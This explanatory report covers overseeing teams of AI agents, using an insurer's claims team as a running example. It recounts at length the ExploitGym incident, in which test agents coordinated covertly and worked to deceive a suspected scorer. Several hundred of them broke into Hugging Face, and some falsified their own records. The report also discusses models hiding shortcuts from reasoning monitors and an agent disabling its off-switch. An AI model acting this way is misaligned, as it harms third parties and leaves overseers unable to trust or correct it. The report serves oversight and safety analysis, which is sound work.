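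Newer methods trace the work backwards, much as the manager did. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, first have a model find the step where the failure becomes visible. The model then maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It searches separately for loops in which agents kept trying without making progress. At most four candidates remain, and the model assesses whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

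The newest models do fairly well even without such a procedure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply gave several of these models the logs and asked them to identify the faulty step. The table compares these results with the 2025 baseline. The long and short logs come from Zhang and colleagues' collection, and the short ones average about nine steps.

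| Logs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and short | Best method in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Long | Random guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Long | Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Long | Opus 5, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Short | Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Short | Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Short | GPT-5.6 Terra, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 65.1% | 52.4% |

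Small differences in the table mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long logs come from a test of only 28 runs. Opus 5 found the right agent in 23 of them and the right step in 10, while the older Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11. The wide gap between naming the agent and naming the step is more reliable because it appears in both studies.

Models seem to find the cause of a failure more easily when it was inserted artificially. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs up to a certain point and then inserted an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only the errors that turned success into failure. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3.8-Max found the right step in 72% of these runs, but in only 12% of the long logs from 2025. The known causes make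 the scores more trustworthy, but each run has one clean error, unlike the bicycle claim.

Several interacting faults are much harder to identify. *AgentSoV* (2026) reports a test in which methods had to name every fault in a run. GPT-5.5, reading step by step, produced the exact set in 8.3% of cases, about the same as random guessing. A method that modelled how errors spread between agents reached 46.8%. GPT-5.5 put a real fault at the top of its list 68% of the time, so it could often give an investigator a starting point even when its full list was wrong.

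The answer keys are uncertain too. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, had four leading models judge failed coding runs. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact faulty step in only 21 of 57 cases. When given ten successful runs, one of the two newest judges reported mistakes in eight and the other in all ten. A supervisor who gave either of these two judges a successful run would usually receive a plausible account of an error that had done no harm.

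Rerunning the work avoids some of this guesswork. Shen, Tang and colleagues restarted agents from successive points in a failed run and estimated the chance of success from each. A sharp drop between two points shows where the run went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that models traced failures better when they had the full record of a run, and better still when they could replay it. The insurer could restart the bicycle claim ten times with the customer's remark restored. If the assessment agent then found the old record eight times, the omission mattered. The reruns would have to use a copy of the database and be unable to send money.

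Tracing is becoming cheap enough to apply to every failure. In four comparisons, Luo and colleagues' method was slightly more accurate than the best rival and used 66% to 90% less text. The comparisons included a collection of runs that averaged 156 steps. Su and colleagues trained a small model that identified the right agent in 68% of the long logs, and running it on the whole test, including the short logs, cost $0.16. A much larger model cost $3.55 and was right less often.

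At these levels of accuracy, the manager should treat an automated finding as a place to start reading. No one should withdraw an agent or change its instructions because of a single finding. Findings are more useful when many are taken together, since Zhang and colleagues found that automated methods were better at showing which agents failed most often than at explaining a particular failure. If the tool attributed 40 of 60 underpaid claims to the orchestrator, the manager would have good reason to examine what the orchestrator leaves out.

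### What agents write about their own conduct

Much of a trace consists of reasoning that the agent wrote before acting. This reasoning can reveal motives that don't show in the agent's messages. In Anthropic's server experiment, the agent that wanted a contest favouring Rust reminded itself in its reasoning not to be seen as "metric shopping".

But an agent's reasoning does not always match its behaviour. Cemri and colleagues classed 13.2% of the failures they catalogued as mismatches of this kind. For instance, the assessment agent might write that it will check the customer's earlier records but then open only the current one. The manager can catch this by comparing the written reasoning with the database's log, which the agent does not write.

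Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A supervisor who relied on the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

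An insurer that buys its models cannot repeat this mistake in training, but it could create a similar incentive when choosing between versions of an agent. If it picked the version that mentioned shortcuts less often, it might select the less candid one. It should instead count the shortcuts each version took, using records of what the agents did.

Asking an agent afterwards who was responsible is no safer. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents to play a game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine locations, and those with larger rewards carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair's result depended on the midpoint of their two choices. After each round, the players divided the credit or blame between them.

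The people who gave more weight to their partner's interests were also less inclined to claim credit and avoid blame. Among the agents, this link was weak, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that what agents said about responsibility was largely unrelated to their willingness to compromise, and warn against relying on such statements for oversight.

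The warning is sensible, but the experiment only partly supports it. The agents accepted more responsibility when they had chosen the riskier location, much as people did, so their accounts were not arbitrary. All the agents ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that gave them a particular attitude to risk. The experiment also did not test whether an agent would admit to a mistake at work. If the claims manager asked the orchestrator why it had left out the customer's remark, the answer might be accurate, but the manager would have to check it against the trace.

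A model's internal activity may also contain information that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of seven small models as the models read logs of failed runs. On the short logs, a probe for one version of the Qwen model found the faulty step in 48% of cases, while the best method of asking that model directly found it in 14%.

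This may overstate how much information the models held, because the probes were trained on logs with the answers marked and could have picked up general clues about where failures tend to occur. Few insurers could use the technique, since it requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies selling models as an online service do not usually provide.

### Whether agents' messages are becoming harder to read

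Reid and colleagues worry that groups of agents may drift into communicating in ways humans can't understand. They also caution that some oversight methods depend on features of current models that may not last. Readable English is one such feature. Agents that are penalised for every word have a reason to abbreviate, and training that rewards a group only for its results would give the agents no reason to remain understandable to outsiders.

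There is little evidence that this has begun. The messages Anthropic published in August 2026 are in ordinary English, even where the agents were doing something they might have wanted to hide. One of the price-fixing sellers wrote that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". But these examples come from one company's models, and researchers tend to quote messages their readers can follow, so they don't prove that agents' messages will stay readable.

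The difficulties in these experiments came more from missing information and volume than from strange language. The sellers who matched prices through a public list sent no messages to decipher, and the orchestrator's request about the bicycle was already clear, so making agents write better English would have solved neither problem.

To detect a trend, someone has to repeat the same measurement. Each month, the insurer could pick 50 handoffs at random and have an employee outside the claims team write down what the sending agent requested in each. At a minute each, this would take less than an hour. The manager could then compare the employee's answers with what the receiving agents did. If the employee misread two handoffs in January and ten in June, the insurer would have evidence that its agents were becoming harder to follow, and could require the agents to put amounts, sources and unanswered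 questions in fixed fields.

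## Checking whether the group is gaming its task

Specification gaming means satisfying a stated goal or score in a way that defeats its purpose. A group of agents can do this even while explaining every step in clear English. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected early examples in *Specification gaming*, including a program that learned to race a boat in a video game. Its designers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, so it circled the same few targets and never finished the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the same example to introduce a far more serious case, in which hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's systems while trying to pass a test.

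The claims team could game its five-day target by closing a claim on the fifth day and opening a new one for the same burst pipe. This would restart the count, so the team would appear to meet its target while the customer was still waiting. The delegation brief forbids rejecting a claim to meet the target but doesn't mention this. Unlike the boat's program, the agents could work out from the brief that the manager would object.

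### What a group adds

An agent working alone could use the trick only on its own claims, but an agent in a group could share it through a note in the claims database, and every copy could be using it within hours.

A group can also divide the work so that no single part looks wrong. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a spying campaign in which a hacking group had Claude break the operation into harmless-looking subtasks for other copies to carry out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the harm in the separate parts. People directed that campaign, but agents gaming their own task could produce the same effect without planning to. If one agent closed the claim as inactive and another opened the new one, each trace would show an ordinary administrative step.

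Agents may also treat what their peers do as permission. One of OpenAI's agents recognised that the break-in was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It is unclear how much difference the peers made. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find one another unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually easy to persuade.

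Anderson also cites an example of the problem outside OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between separate test runs.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The test gives an agent a program and one particular flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did.

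Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators did not intend this, and they estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever answered correctly. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among these 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. But Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw.

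The agents could reach only a few services, including a shared store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, and another agent later confirmed that it worked. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting it. But some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also examine how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI had not built. OpenAI reports that this did not improve their scores.

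The work became surprisingly well organised. An agent with a large budget took over as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. It had other agents recruit volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own tasks but might help everyone else. One agent hesitated because it had so much budget left, but it agreed to sacrifice its run after others urged it to.

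On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used them and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its systems. Once one agent had shown that a method of breaking in worked, hundreds abandoned other projects to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage took part, and the total reached about 700. They obtained credentials, private data and, according to OpenAI's technical report, four private code repositories.

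The agents seem to have mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classifier examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Many had several motives, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) had said only that the agents were looking for solutions.

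Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The veto is mildly encouraging, but both agents looked to the group for permission. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

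A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another observed that there was no user to notify. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

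A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

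### Why OpenAI found out so late

OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. It also left off the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a good reason to switch off refusals, since the tests can't measure how well a model hacks if it declines to try, but a poor reason to skip monitoring, which can detect misconduct without blocking anything.

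According to OpenAI's technical report, other security monitoring detected suspicious network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Another team had noticed similar behaviour in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

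OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote very openly about cheating. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so the estimate only measures how well the monitors detect a known case. A model trained to write less candidly would be harder to catch.

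Researchers disagree about what lesson to draw. AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, who blames the company for sidelining basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra, one of the investigators, says that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will find new holes.

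Khlaaf has a strong case about July, given the warnings OpenAI had received. Cotra's argument matters more to an insurer, because the claims agents have to share a database to do their jobs, while OpenAI could have given each test agent its own package store.

### How the investigators worked

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and on a copy of the message board, whose roughly 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files.

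Nobody could read all this in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. The agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and the researchers read selected passages themselves.

To check whether they had the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the source of each. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. They therefore had transcripts from nearly all the agents involved, though many of these were missing short stretches. Their earlier collection of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for known signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30% of the activity. An earlier automated search for deception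 had missed the falsified records, which were discovered only on the third visit.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol was a weakness, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It often took the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have made their conduct look more innocent than it was. The researchers did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

The researchers' access was limited too. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well the safeguards worked. The researchers also could not run the main model involved, an internal prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents. METR had already called for much broader access in such cases. Its requests, listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging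 Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, included running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Critics argue that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation limits its scope, can redact its findings and decides whether to invite the investigators again. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. But they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, which affected some of their drafting decisions.

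The criticism is more convincing about what the investigators could not examine than about what they found. Their report is unflattering to OpenAI, which invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. But in late August, two outsiders searching the public internet discovered another message board. The Next Web reports that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language site for programmers, where they shared ways to cheat. The edits dated from May, outside the agreed dates, and OpenAI had known about them for weeks without announcing it.

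### Training that rewards gaming

Impossible tasks help to explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why they were so preoccupied with the scorer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI found a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but got hold of the original and submitted a copy. The copy received a high score, so the training made similar behaviour more likely. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, agents increasingly explored off-limits parts of their surroundings.

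In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent gained control of the system, changed the time and received a high score. OpenAI thinks that rewarding such behaviour may have contributed to what the main model did in July. It reached this view by reviewing past training records, not by experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

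Although the insurer cannot retrain its agents, it can base their instructions on what customers need and leave out how it calculates the team's score.

### Six checks for the claims team

The manager should first look for tasks that nobody can complete properly. OpenAI could have set aside the 198 unsolved tasks for a person to examine, or given agents less time on them, since it found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. At the insurer, some claims need a police report that takes two weeks to arrive. If 20 of the day's 400 claims need one, honest agents can meet the five-day target for at most 95% of the day's claims, so a manager who demands 98% is unknowingly encouraging agents to game the target.

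Next, the manager should write down the score and the aim separately, and list ways the score could improve without the aim being met. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, but the scorer checked only the flag. If the agents had submitted the flags they had worked out, OpenAI would have overestimated their skill. The insurer wants to pay customers what they are owed without long delays, but its score measures the time between opening and closing a claim. A better score would measure the time from the customer's first report of the damage to the day the money arrives, using telephone and bank records that the agents cannot change.

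The third check is to compare the score with a measure the agents never see. Each week, an employee outside the claims team could call 30 customers whose claims the agents had marked as settled and ask whether they had received everything they were owed. If one in ten of those claims were not settled, the 30 calls would have a 96% chance of reaching at least one affected customer. The employee should keep the answers off any system the agents can reach. The manager should not reward agents for good answers either, because that would turn the calls into another score to game. Secrecy may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents worked hard to defeat a hidden check that they only suspected existed.

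The manager should also read a random sample of traces, including the messages between agents. If 7% of traces contained falsified records, a sample of 50 would have a 97% chance of including at least one. The manager would still have to recognise the falsification, which the investigators failed to do in their first search. Comparing the traces with records the agents did not write, such as the bank's list of payments, would make this easier. The manager could add a few traces from claims the agents were stuck on, where they have the most reason to cheat.

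Supervisors should investigate sudden success as much as sudden failure. If an agent correctly answers an ExploitGym task that no model had solved before, for example, that is a good reason to check how it got the answer. If the share of claims closed within five days jumped from 88% to 99% in a week, the manager should find the first claims that closed faster and see what the agents did differently. The cause might be a better model, in which case customers would also report faster payments. A jump that spreads from one copy of the agent to the others within hours suggests that the agents have shared a trick.

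Finally, agents need a way to report that a task cannot be done. OpenAI plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but has not yet shown how much this helps. The insurer could let an agent mark a claim as impossible to settle in time and name the missing document, so that the claim no longer counts against the target.

Agents might misuse this option to avoid difficult claims. Software could confirm that the document is missing, and the manager could occasionally include an old claim that looks impossible but isn't. OpenAI's agents had a place to raise doubts, but only their peers read it, so reports about other agents' conduct should go straight to a person.

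### How much cheating to expect

Even rare cheating becomes likely when a group does enough work. If a model cheats in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 50 runs, four illustrative rates give:

| Cheating rate per run | Expected cases in 50 runs | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
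| 4% | 2 | 87% |
| 8% | 4 | 98% |

Even at the lowest of these rates, a team that handles 400 claims a day would have a 33% chance of at least one case on any given day.

The insurer should not expect a model to cheat at the same rate in daily work as in a test. Real claims may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat, and the surrounding software and instructions also affect the rate. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, its models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If the insurer's set-up reduced a 4% cheating rate a hundredfold, the chance of any cheating in 50 runs would be about 2%. At 400 claims a day, cheating would still occur about once every six days. Impossible claims and very long runs could push the rate back up.

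The calculation also assumes that agents cheat independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. In an extreme case, 50 copies that each do one run a day and cheat 4% of the time would all cheat on the same days. The chance of any cheating on a given day would then be 4%, down from 87% if they were independent. The average would still be about two cases a day, but every day with any cheating would have 50 cases. With independent agents, even ten cases in one day would happen less than once in 10,000 days.

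Real groups probably fall between these extremes, and agents that can exchange messages may move towards the second within a single day. The manager should therefore not treat a month without cheating as proof that the group is safe.

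## Looking for side effects nobody asked for

Agents that do their task honestly can still cause harm outside it. After a storm, the claims team might email local roofers to confirm every repair quote. The customers receive the right amounts and no agent exploits a loophole, but a roofer with two employees gets 60 emails a day and misses calls from people with leaking roofs. The missed calls are a side effect because the task did not require them and the specification did not penalise them.

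In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the example of a cleaning robot to distinguish side effects from gaming. If the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean, it has caused a side effect. If it disables its own vision so that it cannot find any mess, it has gamed its reward. The designer wrote the wrong goal in both cases, but the robot that broke the vase did clean the floor, so checking the score more carefully would expose the gaming but not the side effect.

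A goal that covers only one part of the robot's surroundings gives no weight to the rest. Amodei and colleagues expect unplanned changes to do harm on average, because the way a place already is may reflect what people want. Some side effects are welcome, though. If the agents' questions led roofers to write clearer quotes, nobody would need to prevent that.

### Why side effects go unnoticed

Often nobody measures side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Software compared every change an agent made with a list of the changes the user had authorised. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and also commenting on the linked internal ticket counts as an unauthorised change. Agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, but 12.8% of those successful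 runs included an unauthorised change, which an organisation that counted only completed tasks would have missed.

The 12.8% figure overstates the problem, because more than half of the violations came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any change counted as a violation. On the clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The test also doesn't count what an agent reads, so an agent that overloaded a database with lookups could get a perfect score.

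Side effects also go unnoticed because they fall on people who had no part in the decision, a kind of harm economists call an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates expected harm by multiplying the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and how far the error spreads, then adding up the results for every party the action reaches. A clerk who misreads one page places one bad order, while the agent in the book's example places forty before anyone checks.

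The outsider harmed by a side effect may work for the same organisation. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave agents separate programming tasks in a shared workspace. Each agent could change only the files it owned, and a reviewer had to approve any change to somebody else's files. When the reviewer became unavailable, agents started making changes for one another, although nobody had told them to help or rewarded them for it. This happened in 58.8% of runs in the main experiment. On tasks that contained a trap, 43.7% of the changes agents completed for one another harmed an absent team, even though there was a safe way to make the same change.

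The agents did not know about the harm and their rewards did not reflect it, so the experiment does not show that they would knowingly hurt another team. But every agent changed only files it was allowed to change, so checking permissions is not enough. Choudhury and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which an agent may directly change only what its current task needs. This prevents all such favours, including harmless ones. At the insurer, an agent working on a burst-pipe claim could edit that claim but not the customer's three earlier ones.

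### Two hundred agents and one weather service

Sometimes each agent's contribution to a side effect is too small to notice. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses the term "system-level alignment failure" for individually harmless actions that combine, through a shared environment, to cause avoidable harm.

Suppose the insurer runs 200 copies of the assessment agent after a storm. Each looks up wind speeds from a small weather service that can answer 60 queries a second. Each agent sends one query every two seconds, the most it is allowed, so together they send 100 a second. Farmers and a harbour office send another 20, so the service receives 120 queries a second and can answer only half of them. If it drops queries at random, half of the farmers' queries fail even though the farmers have changed nothing.

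No agent's trace would contain a broken rule. Switching off one agent would reduce the load only from 120 to 119.5, so no single agent seems to matter. If the agents also repeat their failed queries, the load rises further. The whole group must stay below 40 queries a second to leave the other users their 20, so each agent can send one query every five seconds.

Members of large groups have a weaker incentive to show such restraint. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. In one of their games, each player either keeps one point or puts it into a fund, which is doubled and divided equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with two points instead of one. But a contributed point returns only half a point to its contributor in a group of 4, and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

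The researchers had three small models write strategies for this game and two others, under instructions to be either selfish or collective. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings fell. These were simple games between anonymous players who could not talk, so the result is better evidence about the incentive than about claims agents. The insurer owns all 200 of its agents and can give them one limit, which separate companies cannot do so easily. Willis and colleagues mention programs that gathered training data for language models and sent so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some went down.

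### Putting a price on change

Nobody can list every vase in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalising change itself, or giving the agent a limited budget of impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wrote the idea as a formula in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step the agent receives

reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

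where d is the distance between the world as it is and a baseline for comparison, and β sets how much that distance counts. A robot that can walk around a vase loses little time by doing so, and the penalty makes the detour worthwhile. A robot that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, which is the obvious choice, the agent is penalised for any difference, including changes it didn't cause. This gives it a reason to stop other people from changing things. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be an irreversible change.

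Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this, but creates a different problem. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to undo the deviation.

Their preferred baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized only once for each change and gains nothing by undoing good work. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the method has to predict the results of both acting and doing nothing. Doing nothing is not always safe. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box should not suddenly stop.

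### Two ways to measure distance

A crude measure of distance asks whether the agent could return to the baseline. This gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability instead counts how many possible states have become harder to reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

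Here N is the number of possible states, the sum runs over every state s, and R measures how easily the agent can reach s, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully reachable). Suppose there are ten states, all fully reachable, and an action puts three of them permanently out of reach. The distance is 3/10 = 0.3. If the action earns a reward of 1 and β is 2, the agent receives 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. A slower method that earns 0.9 and keeps all ten states fully reachable would leave the agent with more, because it incurs no penalty.

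Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a broader measure in *Conservative Agency*. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent several extra goals and checks how an action changes its ability to achieve each one. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation the distance is

d = (1/M) × Σ |V(baseline) − V(current)|

where M is the number of extra goals and V is how well the agent could do on one of them. If an action lowers one V from 8 to 6 and raises another from 5 to 9, the changes are 2 and 4 and the distance is 3.

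Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gains in capability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off can achieve more of almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise it for doing so. In small simulated worlds, as few as five randomly generated extra goals were enough to prevent several kinds of side effect. However, the version that looked only one step ahead still disabled its off-switch, because most of the benefit came later.

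Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues tested these measures in small simulated worlds made of squares. An insurer can't list every possible state of its database, its customers and a weather service, but the formulas are still a useful way to think about side effects. For example, if the insurer keeps old versions of customer records, it can restore any earlier version after an agent makes a wrong edit.

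### Dividing the blame

When several agents cause a side effect together, no single agent can tell from a group penalty what it should change. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) addresses this problem. Its example is a warehouse where robots carry shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot with a large shelf causes no problem, but several at once block the corridor for human workers.

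Their method compares the joint penalty with the lowest penalty each robot could have achieved by changing something it controls, such as the size of its shelf, while everything else stayed the same. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each robot gets a score

b = ½ × (highest possible penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty this robot could achieve)

and then a share of the current penalty in proportion to its score. Suppose the current penalty is 10, which is also the highest possible. Robot A could have reduced it to 2 and robot B only to 8. Their scores are 9 and 6, so A receives 6 points of the penalty and B receives 4. A robot that could have done nothing would still receive some blame, which seems unfair but matters little if the aim is to find the robots worth changing.

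In simulations, correcting only the half of the robots assigned the most blame reduced side effects considerably. In a test with two real robots, the share of harmful situations fell from 40.33% to 10.33%. An older method, which also estimates each robot's contribution, left it at 38.86%. The layout made some side effects unavoidable, because the robots had to complete their deliveries first.

The method needs a monitor that can already identify harmful situations and rate how bad they are, which a supervisor looking for unforeseen side effects does not have. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also assume that each robot is harmless on its own. That is true of the weather queries, but an agent that overwrites the wrong record does harm by itself.

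Testing agents one at a time can overstate each one's responsibility for a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) considers a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step alone prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible and the blame adds up to 200%. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each step's effect over every combination of the others and assigns half the blame to each.

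In the weather service case, a one-at-a-time test would find none of the 200 agents responsible, because the service would still be overloaded without any one of them. The Shapley value and Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method would both assign each agent 1/200 of the blame, since the agents are identical. *BLADE* (2026) distinguishes the place where an error begins from the places that pass it on, but this case has no error to trace. When the blame is divided equally, the manager should change the shared limit. If one agent were sending ten queries a second, its share would be larger, and the manager should fix that agent first.

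### How much of this has reached language-model agents

In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) observe that researchers have mostly looked for language-model agents' side effects during evaluation rather than training. Kovalenko and Redchych sort tools by what they do to the world and set a rule of conduct for each kind. For example, an agent should read a record before changing it and ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipient will have read it.

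Small models trained this way became much better at their tasks, but only partly learned to apply the confirmation rule to tools they had not seen before. A widely used standard for connecting agents to tools already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, although the labels are only advisory. They would help the insurer decide which actions need approval, but would not protect the weather service, because every query it receives is read-only.

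Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closest to using Turner and colleagues' penalty on language-model agents. They had a coding agent write three solutions to each of 300 problems, and secretly told it to plant a security flaw in about half of the most thorough ones. They scored each solution with ten calls to a weaker model. The penalty was the total difference between these scores and those of a quick, minimal baseline solution.

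Their method adjusts the weight of the penalty, λ, during use:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 if the chosen solution was harmful and 0 if not, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With a target of 5% and an η of 0.3, one harmful choice raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless choice lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless choices therefore cancel out one harmful choice, which matches the 5% target.

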